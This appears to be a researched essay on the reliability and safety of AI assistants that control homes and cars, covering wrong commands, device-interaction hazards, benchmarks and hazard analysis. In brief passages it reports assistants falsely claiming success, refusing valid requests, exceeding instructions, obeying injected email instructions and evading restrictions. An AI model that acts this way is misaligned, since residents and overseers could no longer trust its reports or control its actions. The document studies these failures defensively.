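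Understanding requests caused a different set of problems. The first version looked for keywords such as "bedroom" and "lights", and had to learn that "family room" and "living room" meant the same place. "My office" meant one room when Zuckerberg asked for more air conditioning and another when his wife, Priscilla Chan, did. If someone asked for a song without naming a room, the system might play it loudly where the couple's daughter was supposed to be napping. Music was harder than lighting because small changes in wording could change the meaning. "Play someone like you" asks for a particular Adele song, while "play someone like adele" asks for a different singer.

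The door was the riskiest thing that Zuckerberg connected. The system used several cameras to detect and identify a visitor's face, then checked a list of people he was expecting before letting anyone in. The list is a sensible form of least privilege, since it keeps out even a recognised friend who isn't expected that day. Zuckerberg gave no error rate for the face recognition and did not discuss what would happen if someone gained access to the phone or messaging account he used to control the house. The problems he reported were typical of a hobby project in a cooperative household, and most were only annoying.

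### The shared assumptions and the command chain

Many of these works assume, to some degree, that the assistant understands everything, is loyal to its one owner, works with every machine, has unlimited authority, and is the same individual on every device. JARVIS is the clearest example of these five assumptions. Each one hides a stage at which a real command can fail.

Stark can mutter half a sentence and get what he wanted, but a real assistant has to recognize the speech, interpret it and plan what to do. Large language models have removed much of the difficulty that Zuckerberg had with vocabulary, and a current one would easily distinguish his two Adele requests. But the words "my office" still do not identify the speaker, and the assistant needs sensors, not just skill with language, to detect that a child has just fallen asleep.

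An assistant that serves a single owner hardly needs to check permissions, because whatever the owner says is allowed. Few homes are like this. The two adults in the Zuckerberg household used the same words for different rooms, and the plot of *Smart House* depends on a son and a father giving the same system conflicting instructions. A real assistant's manufacturer can also change how it behaves overnight with an update.

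KITT can open electronic locks and take money from cash machines that it has never encountered. This skips the steps of finding a device in the assistant's inventory and forming a tool call that the device accepts. Zuckerberg's toaster better shows what happens without a common format. Matter has since supplied such a format for many household devices, though not for cars or general-purpose robots.

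Unlimited authority is convenient for a screenwriter because a hero who had to approve each movement of his suit would struggle to fight. It also makes HAL dangerous. HAL may need access to the doors, the small craft and the life support at various times, but nothing in the story requires one program to have all three at once. People who expect an assistant like JARVIS will probably see a restriction such as Gemini's refusal to unlock doors as a defect, and companies will be under pressure to remove it.

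The last assumption, that the assistant has one identity, is the easiest to miss because products encourage it. JARVIS remembers in the suit what Stark told it in the workshop. A real assistant with one name and voice may run different software, with different memories and permissions, on a phone, a speaker and a car. Even within one Tesla, Grok and the driving system are separate. Someone who hears a single character may tell the car about a change of plan and assume the assistant at home has the information too. Zuckerberg noticed that people attribute more emotional depth to a system once they can speak to it, which strengthens the impression of a single character.

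Almost none of the fictional assistants have to check their results, which is the last stage of a real command. When JARVIS reports that it has done something, the audience can assume it has.

### How the stories influence real systems

Stories give engineers goals to work toward. Zuckerberg started with a film character and built a working system. He also called for common standards, a demand the industry later met in part. Ducatel and colleagues wrote their scenarios to focus discussion of the European Union's next research programme. Fiction can also make a safety requirement memorable. One scene of *2001* shows a general audience why an emergency door should work without the computer. A later European project on safeguards for ambient intelligence also wrote "dark scenarios" to show how the technology could go wrong and where it needed protection.

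A vision can also misdirect research. *AmI Innovation Narrative* quotes José and colleagues, who complained in 2010 that much of the work on ambient intelligence still went into building systems, "very often from scratch", to make the scenarios possible. They had expected a growing body of shared principles and solved problems by then. A scenario describes a finished scene, such as a car opening for Maria, which a team can reproduce in a laboratory without solving the problems that would arise in a million cars.

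The stories are most misleading about the likely causes of harm. HAL, Proteus, PAT and VIKI all turn against people, and even *Knight Rider* has a renegade prototype called KARR. Writers mostly leave out outages, lost messages and misheard commands, or use them for a joke, as in *Iron Man 3*, because they are harder to dramatize than a machine with a grievance, which an actor can voice. Viewers who have learned to watch for a sinister tone will get no warning when a polite assistant sets the wrong oven to 200 degrees.

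The fear of disobedient machines has some basis, since real AI agents have exceeded their instructions. Many of the defences are also the same whatever the cause. A manual latch lets the family out whether PAT, a thief or a failed server has locked the door. The bias matters more when people decide what to test, because a company that looks only for signs of rebellion could ship a product that obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

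Advertisers and journalists now use "JARVIS" as a compliment. In June 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi released Miloco 2.0, free software that connects an AI agent to its household devices. *智能家居终于“智能”了！有记忆、能认人的“贾维斯”，小米先交卷了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, announced that a home-grown "Jarvis" had really entered the home. It describes a system that recognises each family member and keeps a file on their habits and health. The system can warn a distracted cook that the oil is about to overheat, remind an elderly parent to take medicine and switch off a child's television after a set time.

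The name covers several separate parts. Miloco runs on a computer in the home and uses a cloud model to interpret what the cameras and sensors pick up. It then passes a description of events to a separate agent, OpenClaw, which plans what to do and sends commands back through Miloco. 智东西 presents this separation as a privacy benefit because the agent never receives the raw images. But the agent therefore can't check the images if Miloco has mistaken one grandparent for the other.

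According to the article's passage on safety, Xiaomi leaves no risk at all, but the passage covers only personal data, specifically how long the system stores recordings and who can delete them. It does not address what happens when Miloco reminds the wrong person to take the medicine.

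## Wrong commands and false reports of success

An assistant can do harm without an intruder or a faulty machine if it sends a command the person did not intend. It can also send the right command, fail to notice that nothing happened, and report success. These errors fall into six kinds.

| Error | In a house | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong device | The heater goes off in the baby's room instead of the study | The window opens beside a child in the back instead of beside the driver |
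| Wrong setting | The washing machine runs at 90 degrees instead of 30 | The navigation picks the right street name in the wrong town |
| Wrong scope | "Turn off the kitchen" switches off the freezer along with the lights | "Turn off the reading light" switches off the headlights as well |
| Impossible request accepted | Asked for the air purifier in a storeroom that has none, the assistant starts the one in the bedroom | Asked to warm the back seats in a car that heats only the front ones, the assistant warms the front |
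| Action only partly completed | The assistant closes three of four windows before a storm | The assistant adds a charging stop to the route but leaves out the school |
| Success reported when nothing happened | The assistant reports that a heater is off while it is still running | The assistant reports that it has locked a parked car whose doors are still unlocked |

How much an error matters depends on the device and on how soon somebody notices. A resident who sees the wrong lamp come on can correct it in seconds, but nobody sees a heater running in an empty house. If the assistant has also falsely reported success, the resident has no reason to check.

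Assistants also refuse requests they could carry out. Refusing is usually safer than carrying out the wrong command, but not when a driver needs the headlights on. Commands that are correct individually can also cause problems in combination, which calls for different remedies.

An assistant can easily act on the wrong devices because it has to work out from a few words which ones the user means. "Turn off the kitchen", for example, doesn't specify whether to switch off the freezer's socket. Google (2026) listed several fixes for such errors in its release notes of 2 March. That command now affects only the lights, which implies that it had sometimes switched off other things in the room. For people with more than one home, "turn off all lights" now applies only to the current one. Requests to turn on the lights could also miss a lamp named "Table Glow" because its name lacked the word "light",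 so Gemini now uses the manufacturer's data to identify it as a lamp.

### The headlights that went out

On 25 February 2026 a Lynk & Co car crashed into a highway guardrail in China after its voice system turned off the headlights, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). It was night, and the driver had asked the car, an electric Z20, to turn off the reading lights. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, cites dashcam video of the crash and confirmation from the company. The people in the car seemed to be talking normally just afterwards, though their condition was unclear.

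The software apparently took the request to mean all the car's lights. When the driver asked for the headlights back, the assistant replied that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. This second failure was arguably worse, because turning headlights on at night is almost never dangerous, and an assistant that can switch them off by mistake should at least be able to switch them back on.

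Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, apologised the next day and announced a software update, which the company sent to the cars over the air. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes the new rule that a driver can turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. This is a good remedy because a moving car should reject the command however the assistant interprets the driver's words. But the rule covers only the headlights, and the wipers and the windscreen heater would need their own rules. Mu's statement also did not explain why the headlights failed to come back on.

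Owners of other Chinese cars tried similar requests. Most cars blocked a direct request to turn off the headlights, but some models, including Zeekr and Deepal cars, accepted a vaguer request about all the lights. A Tesla prompted the driver to park first, and a Xiaomi had to be in Park, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Some makers had probably applied their safety rule only to the word "headlights", when it should have covered any command that affected the lamps.

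Zhang Xiang, the secretary-general of an association of vehicle engineers, told Global Times that the incident was better seen as a stage in the development of smart cars than as a product quality failure. He expected voice recognition to take another five to ten years, or longer, to mature. The Tesla and Xiaomi results count against this view, because a car can check whether it is moving without better voice recognition.

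### How often models choose the right commands

The makers of assistants rarely publish error rates, so the most detailed figures come from simulated homes. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 instructions written with GPT-3.5. A model receives a list of the home's devices, their current states and the commands they accept, and must produce the exact commands that the instruction calls for. Instructions can involve one or more devices. Some are impossible because they name a device that the home lacks or a function that the device lacks, and the right answer to these is an error message. The hardest instructions mix possible and impossible parts.

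Li and colleagues tested 13 language models, counting an instruction as a success only if the model got every part of it right. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, after seeing four worked examples. It succeeded on 84% of possible and 88% of impossible instructions for one device, and on 58% of possible and 38% of mixed instructions for several devices.

Another model, GPT-4o, most often failed by overlooking something in the list of devices. In one case it sent a command to an air purifier in a storeroom that had none. In another, it was supposed to lower a volume of 28 by 3 but set it to 20 instead of 25. It also rejected valid requests, such as setting a bedroom light to 50% brightness, apparently because the light was off. About a third of its failures included formatting errors, such as quotation marks around the name of a heating mode. A real device might have accepted some of these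 commands.

Li and colleagues tried shortening the list by giving a model only the rooms that seemed relevant to the instruction, but the search often picked the wrong rooms. The model then did worse on valid instructions and better on invalid ones, probably because it rejects more requests when it has no record of the device. Training a small model on the dataset helped more. The trained model beat GPT-4o on every type of instruction, but its success rate with several devices stayed below 70%.

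The success rate treats an instruction with one mistake like an instruction with six, so researchers also use the F1 score, which gives partial credit. It combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the commands sent that were right, and recall is the share of the commands needed that the model sent. Suppose a request needs five commands and the assistant sends six, of which four are right:

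precision = 4 / 6 = 67%

recall = 4 / 5 = 80%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 73%

The success rate would count this request as a failure. On HomeBench's mixed instructions, o3-mini had an F1 score of 86% but a success rate of 38%, so scores on the two measures are not directly comparable. Neither measure accounts for danger, so missing an oven lowers the score no more than missing a lamp.

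Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested the mixed instructions again on six models, including newer ones. They drew a random sample of 250 tasks and tried four methods on each model: using it unchanged, improving its prompt automatically with training examples, and running it in two kinds of agent loop. In the simpler loop, ReAct, the model takes an action, observes the result and decides what to do next. The other, Reflexion, adds a second check on progress and a memory of what went wrong.

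The best F1 score was 89.9%, from Grok 4 with an improved prompt, compared with 86.3% with the original prompt. The sample has a margin of error of up to 6.2 percentage points, so the gain from the prompt and the lead over o3-mini's earlier F1 score may both be smaller than they look. The weakest model, Gemma 2, scored below 40% with every method. An owner who chooses a small model to keep data at home could lose a lot of accuracy, although the small model that Li and colleagues trained shows that this isn't inevitable.

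Recovering from failures proved much harder. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez wrote a second test with the help of Claude Opus 4.7 and checked each case by hand. It includes power cuts, internet outages, sensors that disagree, automations that stop halfway and threats to life. On the 25 tasks they kept for testing, mean F1 scores ranged from 33.2% to 48.6% across all combinations of model and method. Grok with ReAct scored highest.

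They concluded that the agent loops did better overall on these tasks and recommended using them for failures, but the scores are too uncertain to support that. Grok scored 48.6% with a loop, plus or minus 10 points, and 47.0% without one. Averaged over the six models, ReAct scored 43.5%, the unchanged models 43.4%, and Reflexion about 42%. A larger test might find a real difference, but this one doesn't settle which method is best. The low scores may also partly reflect the marking, because F1 rewards only the commands in the answer key and there is often more than one sensible way to recover from a power cut.

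Both studies judged the text of the commands, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models available in December 2026 would probably choose commands better, but that doesn't help if a command never reaches the device.

### Gemini's faults in September 2026

In early September 2026, dozens of smartwatch owners found that Gemini had stopped controlling their homes but still told them it had carried out their requests. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that one owner had the problem with lights, air conditioning, a vacuum cleaner and more. Gemini still worked from phones and speakers, and the Google Home app still worked on the watch, so the household devices were probably fine and the fault probably lay somewhere between Gemini on the watch and Google's home controls. The problem affected watches from Google, Samsung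 and OnePlus, so a defect in one company's hardware is an unlikely cause.

Google said that it had fixed the watches, but by 18 September Gemini in Android Auto was refusing some drivers' household commands, such as turning on the air conditioning, that had worked for months. It told one driver that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving" (Horne, 2026, *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*). The cause was unknown, and so was any connection with the fault on the watches. Drivers at least knew to look for another way to turn on the air conditioning, while a watch owner who asked Gemini to turn off a heater had no reason to think the command had failed.

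False reports occurred with smart lights as well as the watches. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* reports that one reviewer's lights failed to respond about a quarter of the time, and that Gemini often said it had done the job anyway. When challenged, it sometimes said the lights weren't smart lights at all. These results come from one person's home, and Google has since changed the software. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an early November update that improved the handling of complex commands. Later that month, Google fixed faults in follow-up commands and finished speeding up common ones, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026).

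Reducing failures will reduce false reports but will not remove their cause. A language model produces the sentence "I've turned off the lights" in the same way as any other sentence, so it can do this after a tool call that returned an error, or without having made a tool call.

### How small error rates add up

Getting a house ready might take ten steps, and all ten are less likely to work than any one of them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times:

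0.99^10 ≈ 0.90, or 90%

With a success rate of 95% for each step, the result is much worse:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or 60%

An assistant that gets 19 steps out of 20 right would therefore make at least one mistake in about four of every ten such requests.

HomeBench's results roughly fit this pattern. Its mixed instructions contain 6.2 operations on average. Using o3-mini's F1 score of 86% as the chance of getting each operation right gives a success rate of 0.86^6.2, or about 39%, and the measured rate was 38%. The close match is partly luck, because the instructions vary in length and F1 is not exactly a success rate for single commands.

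The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that one step's failure does not change the chances of the others. In a real home they are often linked. If a failed hub is the only cause of failure, all ten steps fail together, and a 95% success rate for each step means all ten succeed 95% of the time. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever fail in the same request, all ten succeed only 50% of the time. The figure of 60% lies between these limits. A mistake early in the plan can also cause later ones, as when an assistant picks the wrong bedroom and then sets the heating, blinds and lamp there.

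### Reading back the state of a device

The assistant can catch many failures by reading the device's state after each command and comparing it with the state it wanted. Suppose that each step succeeds 95% of the time, that the reading catches every failure, and that the assistant then tries once more. A step now fails only if both attempts fail:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Each step therefore succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten succeed about 97.5% of the time. The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that an assistant reports full success unless a reading shows a failure, and that it takes another reading after a retry.

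| Check after each step | All ten steps succeed | Assistant falsely reports full success |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 60% | 40% |
| Reading catches every failure, no retry | 60% | 0% |
| Reading catches every failure, one retry | 97.5% | 0% |
| Reading catches 80% of failures, one retry | 89% | 10% |

Reading back is useful even when the assistant can't repair anything. Without a retry, the same 40% of requests go wrong, but the resident finds out about them. This matters because retries often fail for the same reason as the first attempt. A lock with a flat battery will not move on the second command either, so the 97.5% is realistic mainly for brief faults such as lost messages. The assistant should also retry only commands that are safe to repeat.

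To confirm that a command worked, the assistant has to get a reading from the device, since the hub's stored record may be wrong. A reading from a separate sensor is even better. For example, the electricity meter in a smart socket can show that a heater has stopped drawing power, regardless of what the heater's software reports. How long to wait for confirmation depends on the device, since a bolt should move within seconds but an oven may need ten minutes to reach 200 degrees.

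A correct reading can also make the wrong action look successful. If the assistant turns off the heater in the baby's room instead of the one in the study, the baby's heater will read "off". The software can catch this by comparing the state of the whole house before and after the request and looking for changes that the request doesn't explain. The assistant can also name the device in its report, saying "The heater in the baby's room is off" instead of "Done", so that a parent has a chance to notice the mistake.

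HomeBench tasks are a poor test of these benefits because scoring compares commands with an answer key, so a model gets no credit for detecting a jammed lock. On the 250 tasks that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez sampled, five of the six models scored slightly or clearly lower with ReAct than without it, even though ReAct lets a model observe the results of its actions. Tests with real devices that sometimes fail would be more informative.

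In a moving car, reading back a device's state after a command may come too late. At motorway speed, the driver covers a long stretch of dark road during even a short delay in noticing that the headlights are off, so the car needs to refuse commands like switching them off. At home there is usually time to check, and ordinary software can write the report from the readings so that the language model cannot fill in a missing result. A resident on the way to work might then hear, "The front door is locked. The heater in the study has not responded and may still be on."

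## Hazards from combinations of devices

An assistant can send every command to the right device, confirm each result and still leave a house in a dangerous state. This can happen when two commands conflict over the same device, when one action triggers another through software, or when an effect of one device, such as heat or movement, reaches another.

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes a home where one app opens a water valve to feed the fire sprinklers and another shuts off the water when it detects a leak. In a fire, water from the sprinklers sets off the leak detector, and the second app cuts off the sprinklers, even though both apps are working as their makers intended.

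In another example, smoke causes an app to turn on a light. A second app treats the light as a sign that someone has come home and switches the house to "home" mode. A third locks the front door whenever the mode changes, so the door locks while the house is on fire.

Hazardous combinations are harder to find when devices affect each other through heat, smoke, light, sound or movement in the building. A heater can warm a room until a separate rule opens the window, even though the heater and the window exchange no messages. Small effects can also add up. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a real house where the air conditioner, washing machine and dryer together made enough noise to trigger a sound sensor. Apps linked to the sensor then turned on the lights and the television and called the owner.

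### A car warming up in a closed garage

Suppose a resident tells the assistant on a cold morning, "Warm up the car, I'm leaving in twenty minutes." The car has a petrol engine and is in a garage attached to the house. The garage door is shut, and an energy-saving schedule has turned off the ventilation fan.

The assistant matches the request to one device, the car, and sends it a command to start. The command passes the permission check because it is ordinary and comes from an authorised person. The car is in Park and has fuel, so its local controller starts the engine. The assistant checks the car's state, finds the engine running and the cabin getting warmer, and reports success. Meanwhile, exhaust fills the garage and seeps into the house. It contains carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people cannot see or smell.

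| Device | What its data showed | What its data left out |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Engine running, gear in Park, cabin warming | Whether the car was in a closed room |
| Garage door | Shut | Whether an engine was running behind it |
| Ventilation fan | Off, as scheduled | Whether there were fumes to remove |
| Heating system | Bedrooms occupied | Anything about the garage |
| Carbon monoxide alarm, if there is one | Nothing until the gas reached it | Where the gas came from |

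No device detected the danger because each was in a state that is normally fine. A garage door should be shut at night, and a fan can be off when there are no fumes to remove. Reading back the car's state doesn't reveal the danger either, since it correctly confirms that the engine is running. The assistant may have been able to check the door and the fan, but a request about the car didn't prompt it to.

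Fortune (2018) cites a New York Times count of 28 carbon monoxide deaths since 2006 involving keyless cars left running, and The Truth About Cars' *With New Technology Comes New Ways to Die* (2019) gives a later total of 37 since 2005. Those drivers had left the engine on by accident, but an engine started remotely emits the same gas.

A timer in the car is a partial remedy. General Motors spent only $5 per car to add an automatic shut-off in a 2015 recall, according to an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). In 2011, the US road safety regulator had rejected the idea of requiring one. According to *General Motors Quietly Installs Keyless Engine Shutoff*, the regulator objected that drivers sometimes leave the engine on deliberately, for example to keep a pet cool while they shop. Congress later forced the regulator to address the hazards of keyless cars, according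 to Safety Research & Strategies' *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*. The regulator's objection shows why the car has trouble solving this alone, since its own data may look the same outside a restaurant and inside a closed garage. An assistant could also defeat a timer by restarting the engine whenever the resident is running late.

The assistant should refuse to start the engine and explain why, even if it can open the garage door first. Health authorities advise against running a car in an attached garage even with the door open. If the household later buys an electric car, the same request becomes harmless, so the assistant also needs to know what kind of car it is.

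### A cleaning robot that unlocks the door

Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe a flat with three sensible rules. The first runs the robot vacuum on a schedule. The second marks someone as present when the motion sensor in the entrance detects movement, and the third unlocks the front door during the day when someone is present. When the robot drives through the entrance, it triggers the sensor, and the door unlocks even though nobody is home.

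Ozmen and colleagues reproduced nearly the same sequence with real devices. In their house, the robot started when the resident left, and its movement unlocked a door. Its movement could also turn on the heater, lights and television and trigger a call to the owner. The door was therefore unlocked while the home was empty, which is when an unlocked door is most dangerous.

One remedy is to require a key, a code or a recognised phone to unlock the door, instead of treating movement as proof that a resident has arrived. This is better than making the door rule ignore movement while the robot is cleaning. That exception would work for the door, but in a burglar alarm it would let an intruder walk around undetected during every cleaning.

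### Thirty devices and a billion states

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of devices. A home with 30 devices has this many pairs:

30 × 29 / 2 = 435

An engineer could go through 435 pairs by hand in a few days. But if each device can be on or off, the number of states the whole house can be in is

2^30 = 1,073,741,824

Testing one state per second would take 34 years, and real devices also have temperatures, speeds and positions.

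Most of these states are harmless because most devices can't affect each other. A lamp in the study doesn't affect a washing machine in the basement. The garage case depends only on the engine, the door and the fan. The other 27 devices can be in any of about 134 million states without changing the danger. A tester who realises that these three devices interact has only eight combinations to check. Finding the right devices is harder, since 30 devices form 4,060 groups of three.

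Monitoring homes in normal use is a slow way to find dangerous combinations of devices. Engines rarely run in closed garages, so a company could collect months of data from thousands of homes without recording a case. Testers therefore have to create these combinations on purpose. Their simulation also has to model carbon monoxide, because otherwise a test with a car running in a closed garage will show only the car warming up as requested.

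Timing makes the search harder. Ozmen and colleagues first tried every combination of start times at ten-minute intervals over an hour, which gives seven possible times for each command. Two commands then need 49 tests, and six need 7^6, or 117,649. They compared this with falsification, which scores each simulated run by how close it came to breaking a safety rule and uses the scores to choose the next start times. A run in which the temperature almost opens a window in an empty house, for example, is a good place to look further. The time needed for falsification stayed nearly constant as they added commands, but they stopped each search after at most 100 runs, and finding no violation in that many runs does not prove that there isn't one.

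### Violations in smart-home rules

Much of the research on combinations deals with apps and saved rules, such as "if nobody is home, lock the door". Celik, McDaniel and Tan's tool Soteria turns an app's code into a map of the states the app can put devices in. A program called a model checker then searches the map for violations of 35 properties, such as the requirement that the door be locked when the user is out. Nine of 65 apps for Samsung's SmartThings system violated at least one property on their own. The researchers also examined 28 groups of apps that a household might install together, and three of them produced 11 violations that did not occur when the apps ran alone.

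Some violations that a checking tool reports may be what the owner wants. One app sounded an alarm when its flood sensor detected no water. This looked like a mistake, but a user explained that he used the alarm to tell when to water trees at Christmas. A tool can report a combination of devices, but the household may have to say whether it is a problem.

Soteria analyzes app code, which doesn't show that a heater warms the room. *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) tried to fill this gap with IoTMon, a tool that searches app descriptions for words about heat, light, smoke and similar effects. Among 185 official SmartThings apps, it found 162 possible chains, most often linked by temperature. IoTMon rated 48 as risky, and the researchers confirmed 37 of these by hand. *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024),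 which also used descriptions, found 99 possible interactions among 60 apps. All these counts overstate the danger in any one home, since few households install so many apps and an oven, for example, may be too far from the temperature sensor to affect it.

The most convincing evidence comes from the house that Ozmen and colleagues tested, because they measured the physical effects. They ran each of 14 devices for 30 minutes while recording data from six sensors, then used the measurements to simulate 39 popular apps working together. The simulation found 16 violations, including five caused by the robot vacuum cleaner, and all 16 also occurred with the real devices. By their estimate, IoTMon would have found only two of the 16 and raised 18 false alarms. When they moved the television and two sensors, three of the physical links behind the violations disappeared and two new ones appeared,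 so rearranging a room can make a home's safety check out of date.

Some tools block unsafe actions while a home's devices are operating. *IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) adds code to apps so that a separate program must approve each action before it happens. The program stopped all 12 violations planted in test apps. It also blocked 16 unsafe or unwanted states when 65 published apps ran in a simulated home with 29 devices. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, as in Ozmen and colleagues' example of a system that prevents the door of an empty house from unlocking during a fire.

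These studies are less informative about an assistant that makes a new plan for every request. A household can check a saved rule once, before switching it on, but a new plan may exist for only a few seconds before the assistant starts carrying it out. People are also unpredictable. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) had language models play the residents of a simulated home and checked whether the models' choices broke any of ten rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together. They used small, older models, which are probably a rough substitute for a real family.

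### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. It suits an assistant well because it starts from the commands the assistant can send, which engineers can list in advance even though they can't list every plan it might make. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the method treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of broken parts, so it fits the garage example, where every part worked.

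The analysis has four steps. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that the controllers in such an analysis can be people, computer programs or language-model agents. An engineer first names the loss to prevent, here the poisoning of someone in the house, and the hazard that leads to it, here exhaust building up in a space connected to the bedrooms.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. In the example, commands go from the resident to the assistant, and from the assistant to the car, the door and the fan. Readings travel in the other direction. The diagram shows that the assistant gets no reading of whether the car is indoors.

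In the third step, the engineer considers how each command could become unsafe. STPA uses four categories:

| How a command becomes unsafe | Example in the garage |
|---|---|
| Nobody sends it when it is needed | The resident decides to stay at home, and the assistant never sends the command to stop the engine |
| Sending it creates the hazard | The assistant starts the engine while the car is in the closed garage |
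| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver starts to back out, and the assistant shuts the garage door before the car has left |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The engine runs for an hour because the resident fell asleep again |

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two kinds of cause. The controller may send an unsafe command, for example because an outdated reading still shows the car in the driveway. Or it may send the right command but not get the intended result, for example because concrete walls block the signal to stop the car's engine.

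The engineer then turns the causes into requirements. The car should reject a remote start unless a recent reading shows that it is outdoors. It should also stop its engine after a fixed time even if it has lost its connection, and only a person at the car should be able to extend that time.

The main drawback of STPA is the amount of work it takes. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only 5 components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that lead to a loss. A house with a car and two robots would produce many more, and no manufacturer can analyse every customer's home separately. Language models can do some of the listing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a similar checklist, although people still had to decide which results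 mattered. STPA also depends on somebody thinking of the hazard in the first step, so an engineer who doesn't consider car exhaust then will not find it later.

### The safety argument for a central assistant

Connecting the car to the house creates new hazards, but it can also make hazards easier to detect. A resident can start a car in a closed garage with an ordinary remote key, and separate products would not catch the mistake. An assistant that can read the state of the car, the garage door and the fan could refuse to start the car. It could also resolve conflicts that separate apps cannot, such as by giving the sprinklers priority over the leak detector during a fire.

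Tests of SHACR, a system that Marghalani and colleagues built, give some evidence of what such an assistant needs. The tests used 203 rules in 70 simulated flats, and 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, found 42 of the 88 when it had only the text of the rules. It found 70 when it also had a map of the rooms, the devices and their physical effects, but its false alarms rose from 14 to 20. With the map and seven worked examples, it found 79 and raised no false alarms.

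Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 56 conflicts without the map, so the choice of model matters too. Current models would probably infer more from the text, such as that a moving robot might trigger a motion sensor. But they can't infer which socket powers the security camera, and in one example a rule that saves electricity at night switches off that socket. Even with the map, Claude without worked examples found only about half of the conflicts that arise through heat, smoke and similar effects.

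To prevent the garage accident, an assistant would need recent readings from the car, the door and the fan, and would have to treat a missing reading as a reason not to start the engine. It would need to know that the car burns petrol and that the garage connects to the house. It would also need a reliable way to tell whether the car is indoors. Satellite positioning is often wrong by several metres, enough to confuse a garage with a driveway, so a sensor in the garage would be better. The assistant would also need a list of saved rules and schedules, since one of them might turn off the fan it is relying on. The device descriptions that assistants use today contain little of this information.

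The assistant would also need authority to refuse or delay a command, including one from a saved rule or another app. Otherwise, a schedule could start the car without any check. The assistant should be able to reserve a device while a plan is running and to stop machines that are safe to stop. It doesn't need authority to silence the carbon monoxide alarm or extend the car's engine timer, and giving it either would remove a protection that works even when the assistant is wrong.

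To notice dangerous combinations, the assistant has to read data from nearly every device, which conflicts with the principle of least privilege. A reasonable compromise is to let it read widely but command only the devices that the current task requires. The household would still lose some privacy, since the same data shows when people sleep and when the house is empty.

It is also unclear how well any system can check a whole plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to May 2026 and found no system that gave formal safety guarantees for complete plans. Monitoring an agent as it acts was the most mature approach and cut unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. Writing rules in a form that software can check is also difficult. On one benchmark, language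 models correctly translated ordinary language into a formal planning language only 25% to 34% of the time.

A household can still use fixed rules to protect itself against the hazards it already knows about. A rule against starting a petrol engine indoors needs only one reliable sensor and no understanding of the plan. A central assistant would be most useful for combinations that no rule covers. It should be allowed to stop and ask the resident about these, even if it is often wrong, because an unnecessary question about the car takes only a few seconds and a missed warning could kill the family.

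## Dangerous requests and actions nobody asked for

A household assistant can also make bad decisions when all its sensors and connections are working. It may carry out a request it should refuse, such as pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, or overlook a hazard its cameras show clearly. It may do something nobody requested, or try to get around a restriction that blocks a task instead of stopping.

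### Why text filters miss physical danger

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a filter, a separate program that screens the model's input and output. These methods come from chatbots, where the harm is usually in the text itself. But the danger of a command to a machine often depends on where the machine is. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

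"Turn off the heating" is an ordinary request in May, but following it in January could kill a frail ninety-year-old man asleep upstairs. A filter could detect the danger only if it also received the outdoor temperature and information about who was at home, and it would then have to make the same judgement as the assistant.

A filter may also check the wrong output. Huang and colleagues describe research in which a model refused a command in words but still generated the instructions to carry it out. A filter that checked only the reply would have missed those instructions.

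Conventional robot safety doesn't fill the gap, because it relies on explicit limits, for example on speed and force. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI in physical machines, point out that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. If a robot is asked in harmless words to hand a knife to a toddler, and its arm moves slowly and smoothly, nothing triggers the filter or the collision software. Robot developers call the missing ability semantic safety, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes as respecting the countless commonsense constraints of working around people.

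### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has published a series of semantic safety tests called ASIMOV. The first appeared in March 2025 in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which also tested giving models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. With the best constitution, a model's judgements matched the benchmark 84.3% of the time, so about one in six was still wrong.

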